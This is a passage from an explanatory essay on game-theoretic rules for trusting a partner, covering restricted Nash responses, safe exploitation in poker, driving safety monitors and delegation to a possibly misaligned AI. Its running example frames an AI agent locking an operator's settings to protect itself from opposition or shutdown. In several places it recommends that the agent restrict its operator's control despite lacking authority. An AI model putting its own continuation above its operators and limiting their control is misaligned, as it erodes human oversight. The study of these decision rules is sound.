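Over many jobs, an agent can lose far more from lacking this information than from a single bad result. Suppose the operator in the running example is either a friend, who always helps when the settings are unlocked, or a foe, who always opposes (own example). The agent can tell which after one unlocked job. It can choose either Open or Routine for the first job, then Open for the rest if the operator helped and Guarded if not. The table gives the lowest probability of a friend at which each plan has a higher mean total than always choosing Guarded.

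| Number of jobs | Start with Open | Start with Routine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 60% |
| 10 | 11% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.27% |

With a hundred jobs ahead, Routine is worth trying even if the chance that the operator is a friend is only about 1 in 370. The agent loses 3 by trying it with a foe, while always choosing Guarded with a friend would give up 11 on every job. But trying Routine first helps only if foes reveal themselves under Routine, and the waiting operator described earlier would not.

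A cautious agent may also create the hostility it expects. If it defects to protect itself from a conditional cooperator, that person will defect in return, and the agent may conclude that it was right to be careful.

This could happen in the running example if operators resent locked settings. Suppose each Guarded job raises the probability of opposition, which starts at 10%, by 5 percentage points (own example), and ignoring stays twice as likely as helping. After two Guarded jobs, Open is no longer the best action under the mean rule. After seven, Guarded is the best action. The agent was too cautious at first, but its caution has made Guarded the correct choice, so someone who checked that choice now would find nothing wrong.

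Trust can become outdated too. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies* replaced an agent's partner halfway through a game. A version of the agent that didn't update its beliefs stuck to its first impression and never adapted to the new partner, and its reward dropped. An operator's long record of help may similarly mislead an agent if someone else takes over or the operator's interests change.

#### Losses that can't be undone

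The table above assumes that an agent can return to Guarded after one bad experience. Suppose instead that a foe who gets full control permanently shuts the agent out, so it loses 10 and earns nothing from the remaining jobs. The minimum probability of a friend that makes Open worth trying is still 54% for one job, but it falls only to 27% for ten jobs and 22% for a hundred. It never falls below 3/14, or about 21%, however many jobs there are, because more jobs increase both the gain from finding a friend and the loss from being shut out (own derivation).

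An accident can end the work as permanently as an attack. Suppose the agent knows that the operator is a friend, but each job under Open carries a 1% chance of an accident that causes a loss of 10 and ends the work for good. Over 69 jobs, an accident is slightly more likely than not. An agent that applied the median rule to each job separately would always ignore this risk, as in the seat belt example.

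The mean rule accounts for the risk of losing future jobs if the agent includes their value. Each job under Open yields about 10.8 more on average than one under Guarded, but carries a 1% risk of losing all later payoffs. Once those payoffs are worth more than 1,076, the risk outweighs the gain. The agent should therefore choose Guarded until the last 152 jobs, then switch to Open (own calculation). If it has a thousand jobs ahead, it should start by locking the settings, even though it is certain that the operator wants to help.

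## Rules that use a learned human model and keep a guarantee

An agent can plan with a learned human model and still limit what it loses if the model is wrong. Most research on this comes from poker and other two-player zero-sum games. A poker player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, but wins less from a weak opponent than a player who targets that opponent's mistakes. Targeting mistakes is risky because it creates weaknesses that the opponent can exploit.

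### Restricted Nash response

In 2007 Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed the restricted Nash response. The agent assumes that the other side follows the learned model with probability p and is otherwise free to choose whatever hurts the agent most. It then plays an equilibrium strategy for this modified game. This is the worst-case rule at p = 0 and the mean rule at p = 1.

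In the running example, a free operator always opposes, because no other response leaves the agent with less. Guarded is therefore worth 3, Routine 4.5p, and Open 5.6p − 10(1 − p). The table gives these values for four levels of p (own calculation).

| p | Guarded | Routine | Open | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | **3** | 2.25 | −2.20 | Guarded |
| 0.80 | 3 | **3.60** | 2.48 | Routine |
| 0.95 | 3 | 4.28 | **4.82** | Open |
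| 1.00 | 3 | 4.50 | **5.60** | Open |

The agent chooses Guarded when p is below 0.667, Routine from there to about 0.901, and Open above that. At these two values of p, the total probability of opposition is 40% and 19%, the same levels at which the agent's choice changed under the mean rule. In a table this small, the restricted response is the mean rule with extra opposition added to the model.

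In larger games, the worst response depends on the agent's strategy, so the agent can look for strategies that use the model and are still hard to exploit. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested such strategies in Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker. They define a strategy's exploitability as how much a perfect opponent would win from it beyond the value of the game. Against an opponent who called too often, a restricted response with p = 0.5 earned 46% of the largest possible gain and was only 6% as exploitable as the strategy that earned the full gain.

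Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, notes that choosing p is equivalent to choosing how far the worst-case payoff may fall below the security level, then maximizing the payoff against the model within that limit. Moving from Guarded to Routine raises the mean payoff by 1.5 and lowers the worst case by 3. Moving from Routine to Open raises the mean by only 1.1 and lowers the worst case by 10, so an agent needs much more confidence in its model to justify the second move.

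#### Setting p from the data

The value of p should rise as the agent collects more data. One way to set p is to find the highest rate of opposition consistent with the record and choose p so that the agent plans for that rate. The table applies this method to an operator who has opposed exactly 10% of past jobs (own calculation, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit and assuming that ignoring stays twice as likely as helping).

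| Past jobs | Highest plausible rate of opposition | p | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 0.67 | Routine, barely |
| 20 | 28% | 0.80 | Routine |
| 50 | 20% | 0.89 | Routine |
| 100 | 16% | 0.93 | Open |

But if all hundred jobs ran under Routine, they give little evidence about Open. Johanson and Bowling's data biased response, from 2009, allows a different p at each decision point. If the agent sets p to 0.93 for Routine and 0 for Open, it stays with Routine, which protects it from the waiting operator described earlier. However, p for Open stays at 0 until the agent tries Open, and this rule gives it no reason to try.

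### Risking only what the other side has given away

According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm showed in 2015 that an agent can exploit an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk, which disproved their own earlier conjecture. The agent risks only what the opponent's mistakes have already given it.

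The agent keeps a running budget, k, which starts at 0. It may leave its equilibrium strategy only if its expected loss from doing so can't exceed k. After each round, it adds to k its expected payoff against the opponent's move minus the value of the game. If it can't see everything the opponent did, it assumes the hidden part was as harmful as possible.

Suppose that in matching pennies the human can also pay the agent half a penny to skip a round (my own example). While the agent tosses its coin, k stays at 0 whichever side the human shows. If the human skips a round, k rises to 0.5. If the agent's model then predicts heads, the agent can show heads with probability 0.75, because its expected loss is at most 0.5. If the human shows heads, k rises to 1 and the agent can show heads with probability 1. If the human shows tails, k falls back to 0 and the agent returns to tossing its coin.

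Skipping is an example of what Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift, a move that would be a mistake against at least one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. Ordinary matching pennies has no gifts, because the human does equally well with heads or tails when the agent tosses a coin. An agent that won't risk anything must therefore keep tossing its coin, even against someone who always shows heads.

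The running example has the same problem. Under Guarded, the operator can't give the agent anything, so the budget k never rises above 0 unless the agent first puts something at risk. Suppose it accepts a total loss of 3 and starts with k = 3 (own example). That is enough for one job under Routine, whose lowest payoff is 3 below the security level. Each Routine job without opposition yields 5, which adds 2 to the budget. After five such jobs the budget is 13, enough for one job under Open. If the operator was waiting for this and opposes, the agent has earned 15 from six jobs. Guarded would have earned it 18, so it has lost exactly the 3 it accepted at the start.

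Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for a game as large as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with its roughly 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the agent already has. This guarantee is weaker, but the agent can start from an imperfect strategy.

#### A guarantee on gains as well as losses

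Ganzfried and Sandholm's method limits the agent's losses but doesn't guarantee that the agent will exploit a weak opponent. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) introduces an algorithm that does both in symmetric zero-sum games, whose value is 0.

The algorithm mixes an equilibrium strategy with a learner that gradually shifts towards actions that have produced good results. The learner starts with very little weight, which would be about 1 in 445 for 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors (own calculation). Whenever the equilibrium strategy has fallen far enough behind the best alternative, the algorithm restarts the learner and doubles its weight.

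Müller and colleagues prove that, if the loss in each round is between 0 and 1, the agent's total expected loss is at most 1 more than if it had played the equilibrium strategy throughout. Compared with that strategy, the agent can lose at most 1 in the first phase, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. But it leaves a phase only when it estimates that it has gained at least as much as it could have lost in that phase. Its earlier gains therefore offset all but 1 of what it could lose in the current phase, much as gifts do in Ganzfried and Sandholm's method.

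The second guarantee is that the agent's total regret, which is how much less it wins than the best fixed strategy in hindsight, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. If the opponent plays a fixed strategy with a weakness, the possible winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the agent eventually earns nearly all of them on average.

Müller and colleagues tested the algorithm in runs of 1,000 rounds of Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. Against an opponent who always bluffed with the lowest card, the equilibrium strategy won nothing. The learner alone lost money before it began to win. The combined algorithm matched the equilibrium strategy at first and then exploited the opponent almost as well as possible.

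The proof doesn't cover the running example, because it requires the safe strategy to use every action that the agent wants to learn about, and Guarded is a single action. The loss from learning also grows if the strategy uses some of those actions only rarely. A 2015 result by Lattimore, which Müller and colleagues cite, shows that an agent that sees only the payoffs of its own actions can't both limit its loss relative to a single safe action to a constant and be sure of catching up with the best alternative. The budget example shows why. If a friendly operator opposes the first Routine job by mistake, the agent has used up its budget of 3 and must choose Guarded from then on.

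The guarantee on gains also shares a weakness with the earlier regret table. Both compare strategies as if the human would have responded the same way to each.

### Checking a strategy before using it

Li and Huang's method, published in July 2026, checks the worst case of each strategy before the agent uses it. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in different kinds of situations. It treats a difference from equilibrium play as real only when the entire confidence interval for an action's frequency is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. It then assumes the smallest difference that the interval allows.

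The agent computes restricted Nash responses to this cautious model at several values of p. It then calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against each response, and rejects the response if that amount exceeds a fixed limit. The limit was 0.15 chips per hand in the main tests.

The check doesn't use the opponent model. A wrong model can lower gains, but the agent's expected loss per hand stays within the budget, apart from a small numerical error. This is true even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy. The table shows the results for 24 artificial opponents, each of which played ten runs of 800 hands of Leduc hold'em.

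| Agent's method | Average gain per hand in the final fifth | Largest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for proof, then exploit fully | 0.034 | not checked |
| Exploit fully half the time | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Check each strategy against the budget | 0.209 | **0.150** |
| Exploit with perfect knowledge of the opponent | **1.169** | 6.11 |

The third and fourth methods used the same estimates of the opponent and gained about the same amount. But a perfect opponent could have won 2.04 chips per hand from the third, almost 14 times the budget. An agent with no check can therefore run a serious risk that doesn't show up in its results.

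Li and Huang also tested an opponent who imitates a weak player until the agent tries to exploit the weakness, then switches to the best response. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it. In 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents in three games, the agent never exceeded the limit set by its own check.

The method is slow to detect small mistakes. It may need around a thousand observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, while 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each kind of situation. Of 12 opponents with small mistakes throughout their play, the agent had begun to exploit one by 800 hands, five by 2,400 and seven by 5,000.

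The budget also applies to each hand, so a loss of 0.15 chips per hand would add up to 120 chips over 800 hands (own calculation). Over the same number of hands, Ganzfried and Sandholm's agent would lose nothing in expectation, and Müller and colleagues' agent would lose at most a small constant amount.

### Outside zero-sum games

The guarantees from Ganzfried and Sandholm and from Li and Huang apply to two-player zero-sum games. Müller and colleagues' bound on how much worse the agent can do than a chosen strategy applies more widely, but the agent can still lose money if that strategy does. Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy may be unsafe, because the human can hurt the agent by accepting a worse result themselves.

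An agent can still use its security level as a floor, as in the budget example (own observation), but this floor may be far too low to be useful. In Stackelberg's model, the leader could guarantee only 0, but would earn 18 if the follower pursued their own profit.

Ganzfried proposes a safe equilibrium for such cases. The agent assumes that with probability ε the human does the most harm they can, and that otherwise they do what is best for themselves. It then chooses its best reply to this mixture. This gives a Nash equilibrium at ε = 0 and a maximin strategy at ε = 1. Ganzfried points out that the human may do harm without malice or stupidity, because they may value the outcomes differently from what the agent expects.

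In one of his examples, a defender divides its time among three targets and an attacker chooses one. The game isn't zero-sum. The last column gives the defender's lowest expected payoff, which I calculated myself.

| ε | Time at each target | Type of strategy | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.314 | 31%, 47%, 22% | Nash equilibrium | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 44%, 37%, 19% | Neither | −1.77 |
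| Above 0.569 | 61%, 1%, 37% | Maximin | −0.96 |

The intermediate strategy gives the defender a compromise that neither standard rule offers.

In the running example, suppose the agent acts first. If a rational operator would have the same utility as the agent, Open is best until ε reaches about 0.46, and Guarded is best above that. If a rational operator would prefer to oppose the agent, Guarded is best for every ε (own calculations). A restricted Nash response would treat these two operators the same if their records were the same, but a safe equilibrium also accounts for what they want.

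A safe equilibrium doesn't guarantee a minimum payoff, though. At ε = 0.1, the agent expects 11.6 from Open with the aligned operator but can still lose 10. If the agent has overestimated how well their interests align, the rational part of its prediction is wrong too. Ganzfried suggests that an agent with a reliable model of the human could replace the worst-case part with that model. This would make the predictions more realistic but remove the protection against responses the model doesn't predict.

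Computing a safe equilibrium is as hard in general as computing a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact method took less than a second on average for two players with 20 actions each, but almost eight minutes for three players with five each.

### A safety monitor for cars

Drivers' interests partly align. Each wants to get through a junction first, but nobody wants a crash. A self-driving car may have a safety monitor that takes over when a crash becomes hard to avoid. The usual design treats the other driver as an enemy who may use any steering or acceleration their car allows, so the monitor often interrupts safe maneuvers.

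*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) keeps the worst-case calculation but limits which of the human's moves it includes. The robot car models the human driver as either a leader, who expects the robot to make way, or a follower, who makes way for the robot. It estimates which role the driver has and how closely the driver behaves as the model predicts, and updates both estimates by Bayes' rule as it watches the driver.

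The monitor then drops any path that the human driver has a 0.1% or lower chance of taking, and prepares for the worst of the rest. If the driver's behavior doesn't fit the model, the robot lowers its confidence in the model. All paths then become about equally likely, so the monitor drops none and returns to the full worst case.

Tian and colleagues simulated three kinds of drivers, with 20 interactions per test. The table gives the average number of time steps for which the monitor took over.

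| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full worst case | Roundabout, new monitor | Highway, full worst case | Highway, new monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | **4.7** | 28.3 | **9.2** |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | **7.3** | 43.2 | **17.4** |
| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The new monitor took over far less often than the old one when the driver fitted the model, and almost as often when the driver didn't. No test in the table had a collision, but even 120 simulated interactions without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 2.5% (own calculation), which would be far too high on a real road.

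Two further tests show why the robot needs both estimates. When the robot always trusted the model, it crashed in 25% of the interactions with a driver who ignored it. When it checked its confidence but used a model in which people don't react to the robot, it took over for 24.7 time steps with a driver who was reacting, slightly more than with the full worst case.

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between real drivers. The new monitor flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the old one did, but it still flagged some normal driving.

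#### Planning for the worst only when it matters

The robot car's planner always uses the mean rule, choosing the path with the highest expected reward under its human model. The worst-case rule takes over only when the car reaches the edge of the unsafe zone, where a mistake could cause a crash, so the car follows the mean rule most of the time.

An agent could do the same with separate jobs. Suppose that in five out of a hundred jobs the machine holds irreplaceable data, so the agent loses 1,000 instead of 10 if the operator opposes it under Open (own example). Choosing Open for every job gives a mean total of 65, and choosing Guarded for every job yields 300. Choosing Guarded for the five dangerous jobs and Open for the rest gives a mean total of 547. The agent needs to recognize the dangerous jobs in advance, but not whether the operator is a friend. If the operator has been waiting for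 full control, the agent then loses at most 10 on each of the other jobs.

### Relying on an AI whose alignment is unknown

In *Friend or Foe*, revised in June 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang study the opposite case, where a person, called the designer, must decide how much to rely on an AI when choosing which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows how often the treatment helps in each group of patients, but not which individuals it helps. The AI may be able to tell, but it is either fully aligned with the designer or fully opposed.

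The designer can fix the share of each group that the AI may treat, and can restrict the AI's information so that it can't identify individuals too precisely. For each choice of limits, the designer calculates the payoff if everything goes well and the payoff if everything goes wrong. The frontier is the set of choices for which neither payoff can rise without the other falling.

The treatment helps 4/9 of the patients aged 18 to 39. Suppose the AI has unrestricted information and must treat 4/9 of the group. An aligned AI treats exactly the patients who benefit, for a payoff of 4/9, while a misaligned AI treats only patients who are harmed, for a payoff of −4/9. Using the AI for a smaller share of the group reduces the possible gain and the possible loss equally, so the frontier is a straight line on which each unit of possible gain adds a unit of possible loss. A designer should ignore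 the AI if they give the worst case more than half the weight, and rely on it fully if they give it less than half.

Restricting the AI's information can improve this trade-off. Suppose the designer limits that information so that the treatment has at least a one-third chance of helping anyone the AI could pick out, and lets the AI treat a sixth of the group. The best case is then 1/6, because an aligned AI can still find people who are certain to benefit. The worst case is −1/18, because even a misaligned AI helps a third of those it treats. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss.

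This makes relying on the AI worthwhile for some groups and not others. The treatment helps 70% of patients aged 40 to 75 and 10% of those over 75. The table shows how reliance changes as the designer gives more weight to the worst case. I calculated the thresholds myself.

| Weight on the worst case | Groups for which the designer relies on the AI |
|---|---|
| Below 0.56 | All three |
| 0.56 to 0.71 | 18–39 and 40–75 |
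| 0.71 to 0.90 | 18–39 |
| Above 0.90 | None |

The designer stops relying on the AI first for patients over 75, the oldest group, where the right decision without it is clearest: nobody would be treated. The designer can't require the treatment to have more than a 10% chance of helping each patient the AI could pick, because 10% is the group's average. A misaligned AI can therefore cause an expected loss of at least 0.8 per treated patient. Relying on the AI risks less in the youngest group, where the decision without it is close. There, the designer can bring the expected loss close to 0.11 by accepting that the AI will treat very few people.

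As the weight on the worst case rises, the designer relies on the AI for fewer groups and gives it less information within the groups where they still use it. Eventually they stop relying on it altogether.

#### When the agent relies on a human

Much of this also applies to an agent deciding how much to rely on a human. Choosing Open for only one job in ten reduces the possible gain over Guarded from 11 to 1.1 per job and the possible loss from 13 to 1.3, so the ratio of gain to loss stays the same. A version of Open without the most dangerous control might yield −2, 4 and 10 for the three responses (own example). Compared with Guarded, the possible gain would be 7 and the possible loss only 5. An agent that doubts an operator may therefore do better to limit what the operator can do than to give the operator control less often.

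The agent should also ask for help with the decisions it finds closest, and the first questions it drops should be those it can already answer clearly. Similarly, in the Off-Switch Game, a robot that is almost certain of an action's value gains little by asking.

Other parts of the model fit a human less well. A designer can choose what data an AI receives but can't control what an operator already knows. Operators may also notice the restrictions and resent them, and the agent may have no authority to impose them. Most people are neither fully aligned nor fully opposed, and they make mistakes.

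Fudenberg and Liang model a designer who makes only one decision and learns nothing from past results. They suggest extending the model so that the designer can use early delegation to find out whether the AI is aligned. This extension matters most for an agent that deals with the same person repeatedly.

### If the human was only imitating an ally

The table compares what happens when the human has only been pretending to share the agent's interests.

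| Rule | What the agent needs to know | What it guarantees | If the human was imitating an ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Nash response | A human model and how far to trust it | The best trade between the model's mean and the worst case at the chosen p | A high p may lead to Open and a loss of 10 |
| Safe exploitation | Its own security level and the payoffs it has received | An expected total no lower than the security level, less any starting budget | The human can take back only earlier gains and the starting budget |
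| Regret minimization with minimax play | A safe strategy that uses every action it wants to learn about | At most a small constant expected loss compared with that strategy | The loss stays small, but the agent may not gain much from a human who reacts to it |
| Checking each strategy | The full game and an equilibrium strategy | An expected loss per round within the budget | The human can cause a loss up to the budget every round |
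| Safe equilibrium | Both sides' payoffs and the chance of a harmful response | The best reply to the assumed mixture, with no minimum payoff | The agent has the human's payoffs wrong and may lose 10 under Open |
| Confidence-aware monitor | A model of how drivers react to each other | Protection against every move the monitor hasn't dropped | A sudden harmful move may be one that the monitor has dropped |
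| *Friend or Foe* limits | Success rates by group and reliable limits on the AI | The worst-case payoff the designer accepted | The designer gets that worst-case payoff |

Safe exploitation addresses imitation most directly, because it also reduces what an opponent can gain by imitating a friend. To win the agent's trust, the opponent must first give the agent almost everything they will later take. In the budget example, an operator with exactly opposed interests gives up 10 over five Routine jobs to gain 13 under Open. Their net gain is 3, however many jobs they wait.

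The disadvantage is that a real friend must wait just as long for the agent's trust. If opposition under Open made the agent lose 1,000, it would need 500 successful Routine jobs before it could try Open once (own calculation). In the earlier example, the agent needed only seven favors for the same stakes, but an imitator could supply those at little loss to itself.
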